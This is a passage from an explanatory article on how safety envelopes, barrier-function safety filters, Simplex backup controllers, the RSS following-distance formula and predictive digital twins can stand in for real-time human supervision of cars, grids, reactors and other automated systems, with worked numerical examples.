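# Safety envelopes, predictive digital twins and risk policies set in advance as replacements for real-time human control

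## Why supervisors leave the fast control loop

Safety envelopes, predictive digital twins and risk policies are ways to govern automated systems that act without a person approving each action. Engineers use or propose them for power grids, cars, factories, reactors, laboratories and, lately, software agents. All three require people to exercise judgement before the system acts. People decide in advance which conditions the system must avoid, maintain a model that predicts its future state, and specify how much risk it may take. Whether this can replace a person who watches and approves actions is an open question, largely because it is hard to know what that person achieved.

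### Fast loops and slow loops

A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. In a heated greenhouse, a thermometer measures the air temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the temperature the grower wants and switches the heater on or off. The air warms or cools, the reading changes, and the cycle starts again. The grower doesn't decide when the heater switches, but looks through the temperature record every few weeks and changes the setting if, for example, the seedlings by the door have suffered.

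The heater's cycle is an example of a *fast loop*, which a machine runs in anywhere from microseconds to a few seconds. The grower works in a *slow loop*, in which people review results and change limits, models and policies over minutes to months. A *supervisor* is the person or team that is responsible for the system but does not choose its individual actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes this arrangement as one loop nested inside another. In the framework, overseers monitor the task, assess risks against the goals of oversight and decide whether to step in. One person can work in both loops. For example, a radiologist may override a single wrong reading and also report the pattern of errors to the people who can change the system.

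Electricity grids have long worked this way. PJM (2025), a US grid operator, teaches its staff that a protective relay monitors a quantity such as current or temperature and operates when that quantity passes a predefined limit, for instance by tripping a circuit breaker. Engineers choose the relay's settings before a fault occurs. They should consider a range of credible operating conditions when they do so, according to *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), a paper from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America.

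### What takes people out of the fast loop

The most obvious reason is speed. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) traces the measurement of simple reaction time, the minimum time a person needs to respond to a stimulus, to Francis Galton, who reported figures below 190 milliseconds for young people in the nineteenth century. Reported averages now range from 200 to 600 milliseconds, according to *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, a study of visual reactions in simulated weightlessness.

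Reacting takes longer in driving, because the driver must first recognise the hazard. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis*, a study of pedestrian detection in city traffic, gives an average of 1.25 to 1.5 seconds before a driver starts to brake or swerve, and 2.5 seconds as the cautious figure that road designers assume. At 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, a car travels about 38 to 45 metres in the average reaction time and 75 metres in 2.5 seconds. The US regulations on eCFR define automatic emergency braking as a system that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes itself. Such a system repeats its sensing cycle many times a second.

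People are even slower relative to other fast control loops. *Circuit Breaker Ratings* (Kasztenny and Rostron, 2018) explains that some grid protection can operate in a few milliseconds. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, forty times as long as a relay that operates in five. The fastest electronic trading systems respond to a price change in microseconds.

Reaction time also understates how long a supervisor needs, because approving an action requires understanding it. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated the silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that rate, a 60-word alert takes 15 seconds to read, during which a car at motorway speed travels 450 metres. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power after fast voltage increases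 and cascading disconnections of generators, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds, enough time to read about 360 words.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, write that infrastructure systems were historically designed on the assumption that decisions would be made at human speed, and that machine-speed decisions now prevent timely intervention. That seems right about control-room staff but less so about the equipment, since relays have long made decisions too quickly for an operator to stop. AI changes the kind of decision made in the fast loop, from comparing a current with a threshold to choosing among actions that nobody listed in advance.

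The number of decisions is a separate problem, even when each one could wait. If every decision comes with a 100-word explanation, reading a thousand of them takes seven hours and leaves no time to think about any. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) notes that continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gained from automation, and so calls people in only on defined criteria. Builders of coding agents seem to have arrived at a similar approach through practice. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36 percent of the agent loops in a public collection, concentrated where the actions were destructive, financial, external or in live production systems.

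Attention also fails, especially when the system is reliable. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes how people who supervise a highly reliable system for a long time grow distracted and less sensitive to abnormal signals, and experiments on vigilance and takeover have measured this effect. A protective relay can monitor the grid continuously even if it has nothing to do for long periods, but people are poorly suited to that job.

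These reasons call for different remedies. More staff or reviewing only a sample can help when there are too many cases, and shorter shifts may help attention. None of these helps when harm occurs within half a second. The alternative to removing the person is then to slow the machine or narrow what it may decide, which *Human-controllable AI* also considers. A grid operator facing a short circuit can't do this, although an office that approves loans can. The argument from speed therefore does not justify removing people from a system that only has too many cases to review.

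### In, on and above the loop

Human oversight is usually described by the person's position relative to the control loop. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and intervenes on exceptions. A person *above the loop* (some writers say "over") sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a weakness in each position: approval becomes rubber-stamping when volume rises, people monitoring the system become less vigilant over time, and aggregate review reveals harm to individuals late. It recommends layering the positions according to the stakes.

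In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the spatial picture of being "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test, because they think the picture hides the difference that matters. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. They call the first role a gate and the second a switch. On a well-known scale of automation, the distinction falls between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind because, if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 and acts at level 6.

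Their scheme includes an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, rather than a separate position above it. A person sets constraints before the system operates, inspects how it behaved, and revises them. In their example of emergency braking, nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but someone can adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance in advance. The constraints must be open to revision, since a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is only design. Under anticipatory control, the supervisor judges whether the space of permitted decisions is narrow enough, rather than whether a given decision was acceptable. People have a similar role under safety envelopes, digital twins and risk policies.

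Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor. In *Humanwashing*, they argue that a robot has a real loop, in which information flows from sensors and instructions flow back to actuators, but most systems that make decisions about people have no such return path. For those systems, the phrase reassures the public without describing what the human does. The criticism is weaker for physical systems such as cars and reactors, where the loop is literal. The paper's advice to ask what effect the person has, and what evidence there is of it, applies to both kinds of system.

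### Control and oversight

A person's position in a loop does not settle what their work is supposed to accomplish. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes two functions that laws and standards often conflate. *Control* aims to prevent failure and takes place before or during operation, at the level of engineering and day-to-day management. *Oversight* takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, correct them or create incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control, so an alarm that flags an anomaly cannot prevent harm if nobody can act on it in time.

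Manheim and Homewood conclude from this that control needs either a person judging in real time what is allowed or a definition of what is allowed, made beforehand. A design without a live human relies entirely on the definition, which is enough only if the designers have formalised all the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits need to apply. Engineers routinely meet this standard for something like a fuel-injection pump, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise and whose behaviour they know thoroughly. Manheim and Homewood argue that engineers cannot meet it where the context shifts or the scope of action has no bounds. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, had already noted that provable limits require fully known dynamics, and proposed a looser, "dynamic" envelope as a compromise.

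Several examples of safety envelopes are less autonomous than they appear. Autopilots have specified altitudes, speeds and weather, infusion pumps have dose ranges, and industrial robots have cages, yet people continuously monitor all of these, and alert fatigue and miscommunication still cause failures. An infusion pump's good record is therefore evidence of how well dose limits work when a nurse is also monitoring the pump, but it is little evidence of how well they work alone.

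The supervisor of a fast system does some control and some oversight. Manheim and Homewood class the human above the loop as oversight, and list institutional inertia and slow response among the ways it fails. But by their own definition, a supervisor exercises control when setting a limit before the system starts, and oversight when reviewing the logs a week later. Review in this slow loop cannot stop the action that prompted it, however good the review is.

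### The three instruments

A *safety envelope* is the set of states or actions the system must stay within while it runs. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, contains a simple example. In the text that Lexploria reproduces, the minimum distance to the vehicle in front is the car's speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. The gap rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, which gives distances of 2 metres and 26.7 metres. Checking the rule takes one multiplication and one comparison, so a computer can do it in every cycle. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action against the envelope and changes or blocks any that would leave it. Some designs add a *backup controller*, simpler and more trusted than the main one, which takes over when the main controller would leave the envelope.

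A *digital twin* is a computer model of one particular physical system, updated with that system's data and used to predict its behaviour. The updates let it reflect details such as a worn bearing in that particular machine, whereas an ordinary simulation may describe only a typical machine. Its *prediction horizon* is how far ahead it predicts. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety design for laboratories that run their own experiments, uses a twin that tracks the real laboratory through sensor readings and command logs and tests planned actions before the equipment performs them. More advanced versions of the twin predict a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

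A *risk policy* is a set of rules, fixed in advance, for how much risk is acceptable and what the system must do when the estimated risk exceeds that level. A *risk threshold* is the number at which an action becomes required or forbidden. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a simple case in which a person and a robot share a welding task in a work cell. A controller has to keep the probability of an accident below a stated value. When it detects a critical event, such as the person standing near the active welder, it acts to reduce the danger and resumes work once the danger has passed. A policy can also require *escalation*, which hands the decision to a person when a preset condition is met, or a move to a *fallback state*, such as a stopped car.

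The greenhouse shows why the safety envelope, the digital twin and the risk policy depend on one another. Suppose the grower sets the envelope at a minimum of 5 °C. If the heater needs an hour to warm the building, a controller that waits for a reading of 5 °C will act too late. A twin of the greenhouse can estimate at dusk how cold the air will be at three in the morning, but its estimate is uncertain. If it gives a 5 percent chance of dropping below the limit, neither the limit nor the forecast determines whether a spare heater should burn fuel all night. A risk policy can settle this by having the controller start the spare heater at a 2 percent chance and telephone the grower at 10 percent. How well the policy works depends on how accurate the twin's percentages are.

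Engineers have built the same dependence into more serious designs. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a component of a simulated reactor's control system runs each requested power level through a fast model of the plant and compares the predicted response with set limits, such as a primary pump flow of at least 720 kilograms per second. When one request would have pushed a temperature past its maximum, the component adjusted the power target. The design in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) depends even more on prediction, because it generates the envelope itself from the predicted movements of nearby objects and the assessed risk, and the envelope changes with the traffic. A wrong prediction would therefore shift the limit too, and a check against that limit would miss the error. The design includes a second channel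 with a simplified model of the world, and its designers want that channel to have independent sensors.

The safety envelope is distinct from the *operating conditions*, the circumstances of weather, load, place or traffic in which the system may run at all. The following distance in Regulation 157 belongs to the envelope, because the car can keep it by braking. Rain belongs to the operating conditions, because the system cannot prevent it and can only stop, hand over or carry on outside the circumstances its designers assumed. The envelope also depends on these conditions, since a distance that is ample on dry asphalt may be far too short on ice. The fallback state has operating conditions too. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions, which is sensible if someone is inside to notice that something has gone wrong, but not if the operator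 uses the car for deliveries with nobody in it.

### The human in the comparison

Any claim that these instruments can replace a person compares them with a human driver or operator, often a hypothetical one. Regulation 157 requires that in certain situations the car minimise risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and it includes two mathematical models of that driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a study of everyday driving. One model generally braked later than the real drivers had and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. The other tended to brake much earlier than people do. A car could therefore match the first model and still be worse than the drivers it replaces.

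Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A safety envelope might easily outperform a tired operator six hours into a quiet shift, but do worse than a rested one who has ten minutes to think or who notices a hazard that no designer had written down. Evaluating a replacement therefore means comparing its safety with that of a specific human doing a specific task, rather than asking whether it is safe in general.

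## What can be proved about a safety envelope

Checking the following distance in Regulation 157 takes one multiplication, but a car that passes the check now may be unable to pass it two seconds later. A proof about an envelope has to cover everything that happens after the check. Engineers therefore look for a set of states in which the system always has at least one allowed action that keeps it in the set, and for a mechanism that takes such an action in time. For some systems they can prove that both exist. The proofs depend on assumptions that people have to supply about the machine, its sensors and its surroundings.

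### Why obeying the limit now is not enough

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule that it must not hit the wall, but no driver or controller can now prevent the crash.

Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² at most. From a speed of 20 m/s it needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. It is safe at 60 metres from the wall, but at 30 metres it will crash whatever it does, even though it still obeys the rule. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that obey the rule the *constraint set*, and use *safe set* only for states from which the system will keep obeying it. On a freezing night, the greenhouse with its slow heater is in the constraint set at 5.1 °C but not in the safe set.

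A set of states is *forward invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, at least one permitted action keeps the system inside. The largest control invariant set that fits within the constraints is the largest safety envelope anyone can guarantee. Its size depends on the machine as well as the constraints. If the car's brakes can slow it at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s grows to 50 metres and the safe set shrinks.

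### Barrier functions and safety filters

A *barrier function*, h(x), gives each state x a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, h can be the distance to spare: the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop. The system stays safe if it starts with h(x) ≥ 0 and its actions always satisfy

dh/dt + a·h(x) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant that the designer picks. On the edge, where h is zero, the condition forbids any further decrease. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Overall it can never fall faster than an exponential decay at rate a, which approaches zero without crossing it.

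In the example, the car covers v metres each second, but braking shortens the distance it needs to stop. If u is the braking rate and b is the most the brakes can deliver, the distance to spare changes at a rate of −v + v·u/b. The condition then becomes u ≥ b(1 − a·h/v). With v at 20 m/s, b at 5 m/s² and a at 0.5 per second, the car need not brake while it has at least 40 metres to spare. It must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 20 metres to spare, and at the full 5 m/s² when nothing is left. If the designer doubles a, the car can wait until it has 20 metres to spare before braking. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) describe the general trade-off in *When are safety filters safe?*: a higher value of a makes the filter less restrictive but more short-sighted.

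A safety filter built on a barrier function chooses the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed. It minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² over all actions u that satisfy the barrier condition. If the controller proposes to brake at 1 m/s² with 20 metres to spare, the filter raises this to 2.5 m/s², but it would leave a proposal of 3 m/s² unchanged. For many physical systems the condition is linear in the action, so the optimisation problem is small enough for a computer to solve in every cycle.

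The main controller can be a person, a neural network or anything else, because the proof doesn't depend on how it works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the controller. This is probably the best argument for supervising with filters, since a team can replace a learned controller every week without reviewing its individual actions for the hazard the filter covers.

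Finding h is the hard part. School physics is enough for a car and a wall, but for most machines nobody can write down the safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches, which differ mainly in how much of the work engineers do in advance.

| Approach | Work done beforehand | Work in each cycle | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
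| Reachability analysis | Work backwards on a grid to find every state that leads unavoidably to a violation | Look up a stored value | Cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Barrier function | Find a function that satisfies the barrier condition throughout the set | Solve one small optimisation problem | Hard to construct for nonlinear systems, and usually covers only part of the true safe set |
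| Predictive safety filter | Find a small set in which the system can remain indefinitely | Plan a path of several steps that ends in that set | Heavy computation while the system runs |
| Model predictive shielding | Choose a backup policy | Simulate that policy from the next state | Rejects actions that some other backup policy could have made safe |

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, a grid has 10,000 points for the car's distance and speed, and a trillion for a system with six variables. Predictive filters avoid the grid because they don't compute the whole safe set. They show only that a safe path exists from the present state, which is enough to allow the next action.

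*Shielding* comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. A shield overrides the learned controller whenever its action would lead to an unsafe state, and engineers can use one both during and after training. Some "safe" reinforcement learning gives a much weaker guarantee. A common formulation keeps the expected total penalty for violations within a set amount, so a controller can satisfy it and still break a safety limit on a particular occasion. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as trading strict invariance for guarantees about long-run averages or probabilities. A guarantee about an average is unsuitable for an envelope around something that must never happen.

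### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

A system can hand control to a simpler controller instead of adjusting an action, as in the *Simplex architecture*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a main controller designed for performance, a backup controller that engineers have certified to keep the system in its safe region, and a decision module that contains a monitor and a switch. The monitor checks the state continually. If the system could leave the safe region within the next update period, the switch gives control to the backup.

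The monitor can't wait for a violation, because physical systems have momentum. It needs to know in advance from which states the backup controller can still recover. When the system and its limits are linear, engineers have a standard method for deriving both the backup controller and the switching rule. For nonlinear systems they have no direct method, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their alternative removes the requirement to verify the backup controller beforehand and checks its plans as the system runs. Each cycle has five steps:

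1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and ends in something the system can continue forever, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the system is uncertain, it computes all the states the system could reach.
4. If every state is acceptable, the new sequence replaces the one in storage. If not, or if the check takes too long, the old sequence stays.
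5. The system carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

The safety proof is by induction. The stored sequence is safe at the start, and only another safe sequence can replace it, so the system always holds a safe plan. This is true even if both controllers produce nonsensical commands. Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. The architecture kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart as they crossed a circle.

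However, the theorem does not guarantee that the system is useful. A monitor that rejects every new plan satisfies it, and the aircraft or robot then follows its initial safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the main controller keeps full control, but only if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence it receives. These requirements are much stronger than those for safety. With this architecture, designers no longer have to certify a controller, but they need an accurate model and enough computing time.

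A machine with several controllers needs backups that are coordinated with one another. Phan and colleagues show this with a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the mission planner's backup sends the rover to the last charging station it visited. This works only if the trip back takes no more energy than the trip out. The main navigation controller doesn't guarantee that, so the navigation component must switch to its own backup at the same time. Phan and colleagues write these dependencies as contracts that list each component's guarantees and its assumptions about the others. From the contracts, they prove that the rover never runs out of power.

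### The RSS following distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) applies the same reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly because they thought road testing could not show that a self-driving car was safe enough. They took a human rate of one fatality per million hours of driving and set a target a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated if the planning software changed.

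The model does not promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes an accident, and it turns the legal duty of care into formulas that a computer can check. The simplest is the gap a car must keep behind another car moving in the same direction:

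d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

The formula compares the two cars' stopping distances in the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car is still speeding up. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car will then brake at b_r or harder, and the front car brakes at b_f at most. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

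Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it starts braking. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 31² / 8 = 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres, so the required gap is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres.

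If the designers assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 31² / 12 = 80.1 metres and the gap to about 39 metres. Their choice of this one number halves the gap, even though the car and the road are the same. If the brakes then deliver only 4 m/s², a car following at 39 metres would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car in front at about 18 m/s, or 64 km/h. Response time matters almost as much. With braking at 4 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need a gap of 127 metres, compared with 79 metres for the automated car.

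A gap formula guarantees safety only when combined with a rule for what to do when the gap gets too small. RSS calls this rule the *proper response*. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a for the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not start. The proof is that a collision can't happen while the gap is safe, and once the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A safe gap combined with the proper response is therefore an invariant set, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_f and does not roll backwards.

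This short proof has needed both a correction and an extension. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error in the original derivation that an engineer had reported on LinkedIn. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) then added a term for a case outside the original analysis, which assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss an earlier collision when the rear car has better brakes. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of 25.3 metres, but the cars collide while braking unless the gap is at least 26.9 metres.

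*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with physical motion, to prove that the car-following rule prevents collisions in its model. It also derived monitors from the model that can check whether a simulated car moves as the model assumes. Machine-checked proof is good at catching algebra mistakes, but it can't establish whether 4 or 6 m/s² is the right figure for a given car.

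Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and argue that regulators should set the parameters, since each one determines what a driver may assume about other people. A very large b_f would cover almost any front car, but the rear car would then have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which in the example means keeping a distance of 135 metres instead of 79. No person has to decide when to brake, but whoever sets the parameters still has to use a good deal of judgement.

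### What the theorems assume

Every result so far relies on a model of how the system moves. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers usually address this by adding an unknown term w, called a *bounded disturbance*, to the model. They assume that w always lies in some set W and require the safe set to be invariant for every w in W. In the example of the wall, if the brakes deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the car must keep 50 metres rather than 40. The proof then holds for every error within the bound, but not for errors outside it. Where an error has no firm bound, engineers can instead prove that the system stays safe with a stated probability, which is a weaker claim and depends on having the right distribution for the error.

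Sensor noise is a problem for the same reason. Koopman and colleagues note that any series of readings could, with a small probability, be wildly wrong, and that a car braking at speed has no time to average out the errors. Missing an object entirely is worse than getting noisy readings of it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that the rule against hitting the car in front can't be guaranteed if the perception system never detects that car. A faulty sensor also triggered the automatic nose-down commands in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

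Engineers can sometimes prove that part of the sensing works too. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a laser-based detector whose geometry guarantees that it will find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least k·x + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For an obstacle of a given height, the guaranteed detection range determines the maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. The guarantee does not cover identifying the obstacle, or detecting one shorter than k·x + b.

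Assumptions about other road users are the least secure, because designers cannot make them true by engineering their own car. Koopman and colleagues list events that would break the RSS guarantee even if every vehicle followed the rules. A boulder falls in front of the lead car and stops it faster than any brakes could. The lead car swerves away and reveals a much slower one close ahead. A lorry spills its load and makes the road slippery, as once happened with a cargo of slime eels. Manheim and Homewood's condition for doing without a live human is that designers have formalised every relevant scenario, which is demanding even for two cars in one lane.

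### What the guarantee costs

A designer can cover more cases by assuming the worst about each, but this reduces performance. Koopman and colleagues calculated the RSS gap for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions. It ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car can hardly brake, to 727 metres in the reverse case. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g or better and the front car at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity), the gap is 40.5 metres. A single envelope for all weather would have to use the largest gap, which nobody would accept on a summer day. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to the spacing of air taxis, notes that the rule formally assures the safety of the aircraft but guarantees nothing about the flow of traffic.

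Filters can also bring a machine to a halt. If a robot's target lies directly behind a round pillar, the main controller steers straight at the target, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into the pillar, and no motion remains. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that such deadlocks occur only on the edge of the safe set, at points where the filter's correction exactly cancels the motion the controller would produce. Rewriting h or changing the decay rate does not remove them. For a system with two state variables and a bounded forbidden region, the number of these points is always odd, so at least one exists.

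Some deadlock points hold only a system that arrives along one particular line, and the slightest nudge frees it. Others trap every system that starts nearby. Mestres and colleagues give an example of an obstacle for which every stabilising main controller produces a trap of this second kind. They also give an equation whose solutions are the deadlock points, so a designer can in principle find them before the machine reaches one. A robot caught in a stable trap satisfies the safety theorem indefinitely, and only escalation or a higher-level planner will get it out.

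Choi and colleagues found a more worrying failure, which can occur because a barrier function often constrains only part of a system's state. The filter may keep h above zero with actions that drive the rest of the state ever further from normal, even though the main controller alone would have kept the whole state bounded. The limit holds throughout, so a supervisor who checks only for violations of it would see nothing wrong. Choi and colleagues derive conditions that rule this out. Roughly, it must be possible to stabilise the unconstrained part of the state while the filter is active, and in some cases the decay rate must be high enough. They conclude that designers should verify these conditions for each barrier function, and call filters without such a check potentially dangerous.

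Needless interventions are a smaller problem, but they have large practical effects. A simple Simplex switch can flip back and forth near the boundary, which wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. Designers can reduce this switching by blending the two controllers, or by keeping the backup in control until a release condition holds. They also have to decide how early the backup should step in. Intervening too soon disrupts the task and makes users distrust the system, which helps explain why the designers of the F-16's automatic ground-collision system ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions.

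### Learned certificates and cooperative designs

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 aims to recover lost performance while keeping the proof, in some cases by refining the filters. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds the barrier directly from a precomputed control invariant set, which preserves the set's exact shape and lets engineers adjust how early the filter acts. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that controllers from reachability analysis are overcautious because they never allow the safety margin to shrink, even far from danger. Newer formulations allow it to shrink there, as barrier functions do.

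Engineers can avoid the trillion-point grid by fitting an approximation of the safe set to samples, or by learning the system's dynamics from data and building the filter on the result. How much they can then prove depends on how well they can bound the error. Schoellig and colleagues report that a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, can support guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Models with a fixed form can be overconfident if the form is wrong. Reinforcement learning without a model of the system provides no guarantee of its own. A learned barrier function needs a separate check before it can serve as a certificate, because it may be positive at a state outside the true safe set, and the filter would then let the system enter that state.

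In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer and the learned layer cooperate. In an earlier version of their design, the safety layer could only bring the car to a full stop when the learned layer missed an obstacle. In the new version, it first sends back the constraints that the proposed action violated and requests another action. If the new action passes the check, the car uses it. Otherwise, the safety layer overrides it with the fallback action. The proof is short because every output either has passed the check or is the fallback action. It assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action exists in every state the car can reach, and that the safety software operates within its stated limits. Most of the engineering effort goes into making those assumptions true.

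The design also lets information flow from the learned layer to the safety layer, which certification standards normally forbid. The safety layer may use the learned layer's lane markings, on the grounds that lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output. That seems reasonable for errors inside either module, but both may read the same camera, so fog could still disable them together.

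*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a learned model set the envelope. Koopman and colleagues had suggested dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a separate envelope for each. The remaining uncertainty is which region the car is in. In *VLM-CASE*, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, estimates this from the front camera every two seconds. Its labels for road surface, weather and light determine the friction and visibility used in the RSS formulas. The controller runs 20 times a second inside the resulting envelope, without waiting for the model.

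Yang and colleagues have tested this only in simulation. The model can label a road surface as dry, wet or snowy, but it has no label for ice. The formal bound on the car's motion assumes the friction value implied by the label, so if the label is wrong, the system enforces an envelope calculated for a different surface. At 30 m/s, the car travels 60 metres between labels.

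## How a digital twin predicts, and how far it can be trusted

The proofs about safety envelopes start from a model of how the machine moves and a bound on the model's error. For a new machine, engineers can get both from the design and from tests. But the model becomes less accurate as the brakes wear or someone fits a different pump. A digital twin is meant to prevent this by updating the model with data from the machine.

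Researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes twins from two simpler arrangements. In a digital model, people move data between the machine and the model by hand. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the machine to the model but not back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically both ways, so the twin's predictions can change what the machine does. The paper cites an earlier review in which fewer than 10 percent of digital twin studies demonstrated the flow from model to machine. Most published work on twins is therefore evidence about monitoring, and much less of it bears on control.

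Engineers first calibrate a general model to a particular machine. Once the machine is running, software estimates its present state from sensor readings, projects many possible futures from that state and compares them with the limits. The software then uses new readings to update the model and repeats the estimate, projections and comparison.

### A twin of a drone's wing

*A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) works through this cycle for a small unmanned aircraft with carbon-fibre wings. The *physical state* of a wing includes every way it could differ from another wing, which is too much to model and mostly impossible to observe. The twin therefore uses a much smaller *digital state*, made up of the wing's dimensions, the stiffness of its skin, a few masses and damping values, and the damage in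 two regions of the wing. People decide before the first flight which quantities matter enough to include.

Kapteyn and colleagues calibrated the twin on a real wing in three experiments. They first measured its length and width. They then loaded the tip and recorded how far it bent, which showed that the skin was 0.73 percent stiffer than the general model assumed. Finally, they bent the tip, let go, and adjusted the model's masses and damping until it vibrated at the same frequencies as the wing. Every aircraft in a fleet could share the general model and have its own calibrated values.

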